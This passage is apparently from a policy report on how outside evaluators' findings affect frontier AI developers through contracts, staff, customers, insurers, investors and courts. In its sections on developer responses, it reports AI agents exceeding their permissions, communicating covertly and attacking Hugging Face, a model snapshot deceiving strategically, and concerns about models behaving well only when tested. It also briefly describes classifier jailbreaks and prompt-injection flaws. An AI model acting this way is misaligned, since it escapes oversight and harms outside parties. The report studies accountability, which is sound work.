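An evaluator's contract can bar it from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Information that a developer considers a trade secret may be what a reader needs to judge the risk. In the example, the company might argue that the list of unmonitored computers is confidential.

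In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have a desk, a badge and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same month to match the commitment.

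Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for an authority that can restrict the bank, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo, while an embedded evaluator can only report.

Negotiations over the details were harder. According to Reuters' sources, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic announced terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará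 investigadores externos* (2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the AI blogger thezvi.

| Agreement | Access | Length | Can the evaluator publish without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No end date reported | Yes, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
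| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | One chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | One review, after which Anthropic may widen access | No |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Six people for four months | Conclusions yes, but OpenAI can keep supporting evidence confidential |
| OpenAI and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory | OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 | Not results about models that only OpenAI uses |

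OpenAI also agreed that METR would study its largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

The Apollo terms show how a finding could go unpublished. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect a model that was working against the company, so it might well come across the gap in monitoring. But if Apollo learned of the gap only from an engineer, it could not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what was missing.

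Thezvi credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable evaluators, but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read staff messages on Slack, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Other critics doubt that even Anthropic's terms can keep evaluators independent. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he expects auditors who share an office and go to staff drinks with employees to find it harder to criticise them. Financial ties are another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first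 embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly, and that the two already run a joint business group.

The OpenAI agreements with Apollo and Transluce will expire within months unless the parties extend them. The reported terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR do not specify who can end it. Any of the participants in METR's earlier pilot (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes, could withdraw partway. No American law now in force requires a developer to admit embedded evaluators, so OpenAI or Anthropic could stop admitting them, though the embarrassment of breaking a public promise gives them some reason not to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation include embedded evaluators.

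An evaluator can also refuse to endorse a developer's conclusions, though this affects the developer only if someone else reacts. METR used its right to disagree publicly in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), where it judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Financial auditors have more leverage than AI evaluators when they resign. If the auditor of a company listed in the United States resigns, the company must announce it within four business days and ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI evaluator's resignation triggers no such announcement. The evaluator would also lose the access it used to find the fault, and other developers might hesitate to hire it.

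### Employees who resign or speak out

Staff may hear about a finding before anyone outside the company does, and they may also learn details that are left out of the published report. They can resign, sign a public letter or go to the authorities.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for handling safety risks who tell the Attorney General or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Connecticut's law is narrower and focuses on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Outside evaluators are not employees, so the California protection probably does not cover them. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking developers to protect evaluators from retaliation,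 according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian report.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, shows that 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymously, had signed a statement by employees of frontier AI companies by 28 July 2026. Amodei's September essay used the statement's phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked to the statement. That month an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Infobae notes that Amodei largely shared Coxon's diagnosis but made any real slowdown depend on other companies and governments. Staff pressure may have influenced Amodei, though he attributes his change of mind to faster progress in AI and the Hugging Face attack.

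Amodei also thinks that recruitment spreads good practice. He asks new staff who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. If a company's interest depends on what candidates say, an audit finding will not raise that interest through recruitment unless candidates mention it.

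Two earlier cases show that staff can influence company decisions when enough of them act together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had dismissed, and he returned within days. The second case also shows that staff may side with management against its overseers. Many employees owned shares, so they would also lose money if an expensive safeguard lowered the share price.

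One engineer who gave the evaluator independent proof would probably matter more for the gap in monitoring than a few resignations. The developer can discourage engineers from providing such proof. According to thezvi, all three of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack.

### Customers who suspend or leave

A business customer might learn of an audit finding from an evaluator's report or during a contract negotiation, but its contract may give it no right to leave early. Tam advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. A buyer's contract could go further, requiring the developer to report serious findings within a few days and letting the buyer suspend the service until the developer fixes the fault, or leave without a fee if the repair takes too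 long.

Without such terms, the buyer usually has to wait until renewal. Suppose a bank pays a developer $20 million a year and has eight months left on its contract. An early exit clause would let the bank withhold about $13 million that the developer would otherwise collect even if it did nothing about the fault.

American officials can also suspend or debar a contractor that they no longer consider responsible, which bars it from new contracts with any federal agency. Debarment usually lasts up to three years. An audit finding alone would rarely justify debarment, but a finding that the developer had lied to an agency might.

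A government buyer can hurt a frontier developer, as a dispute that did not arise from an audit showed in early 2026. The US Defense Department tried to cut Anthropic off after the company refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei lists this dispute among his company's responsible choices and agrees that those choices were costly. Buyers can therefore punish a developer for being too strict about safety as well as for being too lax.

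No corporate or government customer has publicly dropped a frontier developer because of an evaluator's finding. Press reports of OpenAI's revenue two months after the Hugging Face attack became public suggest that customers did not leave in large numbers. They may have had no clearly safer alternative, since Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during Anthropic's tests.

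### Insurers who exclude AI

Insurers could learn of the gap from the developer's application for cover, if they ask about monitoring. But so far, many insurers are limiting their exposure to AI in general rather than distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. If a policy already excludes AI altogether, the insurer has no reason to read an audit and the developer has no AI cover to lose.

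Specialist AI policies use audits more directly. Armilla, which arranges cover through the Lloyd's market, assesses an AI system before insuring against its failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, pairs insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard. Such a policy could require the company to fix problems the audit finds as a condition of cover. But these products mostly suit companies that sell or use AI agents, and the sums insured are too small to cover the disasters that frontier AI audits look for.

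Frontier developers may not lose much if an audit finding raises their insurance premiums or ends their coverage. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's coverage for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though one source said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than two days of OpenAI's revenue at the rate reported a year later. Losing the policy would hurt mainly if business customers required the developer to be insured. No insurer has said publicly that it raised a frontier developer's premium, or refused to renew its policy, because of an audit.

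### Investors and the stock market

By December 2026 Anthropic had filed an S-1, the registration statement that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to Infobae, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI are both seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share sales.

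An S-1 must describe the main risks to the business. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the document leaves out a material fact, one that a reasonable investor would consider important. They do not have to show that the company meant to mislead them. The underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

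This gives underwriters a reason to ask for evaluators' full reports, including redacted passages. If the gap in monitoring is material, the company has to disclose it or fix it before the sale, and disclosing it may be much cheaper. A warning that the company's monitoring "may not detect all harmful activity" might satisfy the lawyers without improving the monitoring, although a vague warning is a poor defence if the company already knew about a specific gap.

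If news of the gap lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $20 billion at the valuation it was seeking. The company itself would lose money only on the shares it sold, so a 1 percent lower price would cost it $600 million on a $60 billion sale. A delay to the whole sale could cost it far more if it needed the money for computing power.

The price might not fall at all, because investors have punished companies far more for harming their own customers than for harming outsiders. They might therefore react more to the false claim to customers than to the danger that an agent could attack outsiders.

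### Using an audit finding in court

No statute needs to require an audit for a court to use one. In the example, the report would help in two ways.

The company told customers that it monitored everything, but the report shows that it did not. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims without proving intent, and so can California under its Unfair Competition Law, which the state is already using against OpenAI. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty if the statement was materially misleading about catastrophic risk. According to Tom's Guide, the FTC has opened an industry-wide probe of AI laboratories. The probe could obtain reports that the public has not seen.

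The audit report could also be evidence that the company knew about a danger. If an agent later used an unmonitored computer to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to show that the developer had been careless. A report warning of the gap in monitoring six months earlier would make it hard for the developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack. In California, a jury can add punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence that a company consciously disregarded people's safety, usually with the knowledge of a senior manager. A report that reached the board would help prove that knowledge.

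The best-known precedent involved a company's own tests. In 1972 a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Evidence that Ford's crash tests had revealed the fuel tank's weakness helped persuade a jury to award him $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the lower sum in 1981.

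Lawyers can use a report to show that the company received a warning even if the evaluator never testifies, but they would normally need testimony from the evaluator or another expert to show that the warning was correct. An embedded evaluator who had promised confidentiality might still have to testify, because a private contract does not usually override a subpoena.

Developers might try to protect reports from disclosure by having their lawyers commission them, since communications with lawyers are often privileged, but this does not always work. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to give a security firm's report on the breach to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the lawsuit. An evaluator's regular reviews are probably even harder to present as legal advice.

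OpenAI also made safety commitments to the Attorneys General of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the original restructuring plan, argues that those commitments cover the kinds of decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. If so, an audit showing that OpenAI had broken one could support a legal case that doesn't depend on SB 53. The campaign is not neutral, and no court has ruled on its argument.

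Developers may be reluctant to admit evaluators at all because an audit could create evidence that they knew about a problem. An American court cannot easily punish a company for not knowing about a problem unless the company had a duty to look for it.

### Which channel costs most, and which acts soonest

The ranking below assumes a serious, public finding at a developer about the size of OpenAI or Anthropic. The figures for customers and staff are based on OpenAI's reported revenue of $70 billion, and the staff figure also uses the earlier example of a model released four weeks early.

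| Rank by cost | Channel | Possible cost | How soon | Has a finding had this effect at a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investors | About $600 million for each 1 percent off the price of a $60 billion share sale, or more if the sale is delayed | Days after publication | No known case |
| 2 | Customers | $700 million a year for each 1 percent of revenue | Months, often at renewal | No known case |
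| 3 | Staff | About $270 million if a dispute delays a model by four weeks | Days to months | Resignations and letters, but no known delay |
| 4 | Courts | From a few million dollars to a court order that changes how the company works | Years | California's suit cites OpenAI's own reports, but no court has ruled |
| 5 | Insurers | Probably millions | Next annual renewal | No known case |
| 6 | Evaluators | Almost nothing directly | Weeks | Yes, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic |

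The costs overlap, since investors sell shares partly because they expect a company to lose customers or lawsuits. Court orders are the hardest to rank, because a judge could require safeguards that cost more than any lost contract, but the developer might have years before it had to comply.

This ranking is based mainly on arithmetic and evidence from other industries. The percentages are illustrative, and no study has measured how customers, staff or investors respond to an audit of a frontier developer. Investors rank first largely because of Anthropic's planned share sale. If the sale had already happened, a lower share price would cost the company much less, though executives paid in shares would still lose money. Customers might then rank first, if they could switch to another developer.

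The ranking of these consequences by speed is more certain, because contracts and court procedures set most of the dates. Evaluators can publish within weeks and staff can resign the same day, while an insurer usually waits for the policy to expire. But investors and customers can react quickly only to findings they can read. If a developer keeps the evidence confidential for six months, investors and customers will respond six months later, when the developer may already have released its next model.

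## What AI developers have done with findings that carried no penalty

Before 2026, no American law on frontier AI penalised a developer for ignoring an outside evaluator. Developers still invited evaluators, and some published how they responded to the results. Their responses ranged from a fix within one working day to no visible change.

### Security flaws that developers repaired

In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions to the AI could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but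 found the flaws after its release, so customers were already at risk.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over several months, before and during the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any harmful request. OpenAI assessed more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute. Some led to product repairs, changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, or further training of its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. OpenAI does not say whether it fixed every problem.

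The same two institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers could get past the screening by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched the flaw. After another jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards, which probably cost much more than the patch. Neither company gives the cost of its repairs or mentions delaying a release.

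These cases support the teaching view. The evaluators found faults that the companies had missed, explained them and tested the repairs, and no penalty was needed. Self-interest also helps explain the response, since customers would leave a product that let strangers impersonate them. It explains the repairs to biological safeguards less well, because those safeguards protect outsiders. However, both companies had promised in their own policies to have such safeguards before releasing models with dangerous biological capabilities, so fixing them allowed the releases to go ahead.

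NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the improvements resulted from CAISI's work, but cites the companies' own posts as evidence.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests, for its Claude 4 models. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved partway through training. Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it inside or outside the company.

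Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's tendency to follow harmful instructions, and found that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. It fixed the problem with several changes to the training, then released a later version that it believed behaved roughly like its other models in similar situations.

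It included no results from Apollo's tests on that final version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the repair had worked. A retest would have taken some time before the release. Anthropic also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial, and that most included an instruction to pursue a goal above all else.

Apollo's advice is weak evidence that an evaluator can stop a release, because it concerned an unfinished version. Anthropic could follow the advice by finishing the training, which it had reason to do anyway.

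### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. The reviews led Anthropic to improve its reports, but it is harder to tell whether they also changed its practices.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might secretly work against people. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report or answered METR's questions. When Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR dropped another 2 significant and 6 minor issues, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

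METR raised the same basic objection to Anthropic's tests in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it doubted that the tests would reveal a model that reasoned about harmful goals without writing its reasoning down. In 2026 it argued that Opus 4.6 might behave well only because the model recognised that it was being tested. A recurring finding can mean that a firm doesn't take its inspector seriously, as at Lac-Mégantic, but nobody yet has a reliable solution to this problem.

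METR also objected to Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Five initially gave answers suggesting that it might, so Anthropic contacted them to clarify and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, which would take one sentence. Its objections to the method remained, including that the lowest answer option covered any probability below 50 percent, which could be fixed only with a new survey.

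A more expensive recommendation was to expand automatic monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10 percent of its use to nearly all of it. METR still recommended this after Anthropic revised its report, but only three weeks had passed since the first draft.

Anthropic had less reason to make expensive changes because METR agreed each time that the overall risk was low. The reviews also came after Anthropic had released the models, and METR based its assessment of Opus 4.6 partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

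### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face attack

The most expensive corrections came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's own staff had warned it beforehand, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May 2026 an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team closed one route, rebuilt the affected system and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not understand how much the agents were communicating, and the attack came within days.

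OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when tested with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI could therefore have reduced the risk considerably with precautions it already had.

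After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. After a severe alert, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

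OpenAI describes the cost and delays as significant but gives no figure. The pause in training lasted two weeks. If it delayed a major model by two weeks, the lost profit would be about $135 million under the earlier assumptions about an early release.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published their independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had announced the training pause eight days earlier and published its other changes on the same day as the report. The investigators may have shared findings before then, since OpenAI (2026) said in July that their assessment would inform its own technical report. But the attack is enough to explain the changes. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.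 OpenAI therefore had reason to fear legal consequences, so its response is weak evidence of what developers do when they expect none.

The table sorts the findings by how far the developer acted on them.

| Finding | Response | Cost of acting | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed them within one business day | Probably a little staff time | Yes |
| Jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers | Patches and a restructured system | Staff time, probably substantial for the restructuring | Mostly |
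| UK institute's reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Repairs to products, enforcement and classifiers | Several months of staff time | At least in part |
| Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 | Further training, but no results from Apollo's tests on the final version | Extra training work | In part |
| METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports | Corrections and clearer arguments | Staff time | In part |
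| METR's recommendation to monitor nearly all use of Claude Code | No change when METR reviewed the revised report | Computing power and staff time | Not by March 2026 |
| Internal warnings at OpenAI before the attack | One route closed, then testing resumed | A longer halt to testing | In part |

OpenAI has also rejected an outside finding altogether, in its reply to the Midas Project's SB 53 allegations. Publishing the missing risk tiers would have taken little effort, but doing so after the accusation might have looked like an admission.

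### Scores on voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models and protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed guide based on those commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

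Those scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well scores zero if it says nothing about it, and a company with serious gaps can score highly by describing its practices in detail. OpenAI had the top score the year before its agents escaped their test environment.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so demanding criteria were not the only reason for the low scores.

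Most of the frameworks lacked a defined point at which the company would pause development. A promise to pause is the one most likely to cost a company money, and it was central to the Seoul commitments. These scores measure the quality of the written promises, not whether companies keep them.

Companies also assess themselves. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists its work with METR and the UK and US institutes among the steps it takes to identify risks. The list shows that outsiders tested the models, but not how many of their recommendations Anthropic followed.

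### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic was one of the few companies to promise a pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

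Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead.

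The first argument has some force, because it describes the same problem that clothing brands in Bangladesh solved by signing a joint contract. Anthropic instead removed its own promise, though it added regular risk reports and public plans for improving safety. In September its chief executive called for companies and governments to coordinate a slower pace.

Anthropic had kept an earlier promise to add safeguards. In May 2025, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protection against misuse for biological weapons, so it added the safeguards its policy required and released the model. Keeping this promise let Anthropic continue selling its models, whereas keeping its pledge to pause might have stopped it from doing so.

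No authority could punish Anthropic for dropping the pledge. SB 53 was already in force, but it lets developers change their own frameworks.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent audit of software that employers use to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. The auditor must check for differences in how the tool treats people by sex and race. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law does not require the employer to stop using a tool that the audit shows to be biased, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

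Employers that skip the audit can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe about $546,000.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Nathan Matias and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 employers, or under 5 percent, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The true rate of compliance is unknown because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, and outsiders cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has no such tool.

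The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints and had received two in two years. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

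A fine of $546,000 is not trivial for most employers, but the expected penalty was close to zero because the city rarely detected violations. Frontier AI developers could not hide as easily, because everyone will know which large developers owe Illinois an audit, while an employer's use of screening software is often invisible. Illinois is more likely to resemble New York after a bad audit result, since neither law generally requires the firm to act on it.

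### What developers and evaluators leave out

In nearly all the audits that the students found in New York, disadvantaged groups were selected at more than 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group, a common benchmark in discrimination cases. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to disclose them, perhaps by deciding that the law did not cover their tools.

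OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the accounts of the flaws that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found in their systems. They would have good reason to leave out a flaw they had not fixed, because attackers could use it. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often developers fix what evaluators find.

Developers can also limit what outsiders examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the warnings in May fell outside the main period. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From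 UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute until after its release. The institute could still find faults then, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

Anthropic could veto publication of both of METR's 2026 reviews, but it announced no veto or objection. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if either had never appeared. Other evaluators' contracts may keep even the existence of a review secret.

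Some omissions from the public record make developers look worse than they are. Developers may quietly fix faults that evaluators mention in private, as Anthropic did when it answered METR's questions. An evaluator that wants to prove its independence may also emphasise disagreements. Nobody can calculate what share of findings developers act on, because nobody publishes a full list of findings.

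### Cheap repairs and costly delays

Developers seem to adopt easy fixes more readily than burdensome ones. They repaired specific security flaws and corrected reports, while Anthropic removed the one promise that could have forced it to stop. Becker's model predicts this pattern. The evidence for the pattern is weak, though, because there are few cases and the developers chose most of them.

The clarity of a finding may also matter more than the cost of fixing it. An engineer can reproduce a security flaw and confirm that the repair works, which leaves little to dispute. METR's expensive recommendations concerned risks that it agreed were low, so a company could reasonably reject them even if they cost nothing to adopt.

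OpenAI's failure to monitor its tests is a counterexample, because monitoring was a fairly cheap precaution that the company did not take until after the attack. Companies can miss cheap fixes if nobody with authority understands the danger, and an outside evaluator might have helped by pointing out the danger. The restructuring of Anthropic's safeguards is a smaller counterexample in the other direction, since it was probably expensive and no regulator demanded it.

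No published case directly tests whether a developer would accept a costly delay. In such a test, an evaluator would advise against releasing a finished model, the developer would disagree, and no law would require it to wait. Apollo's advice came too early to provide such a test, and METR's reviews came too late.
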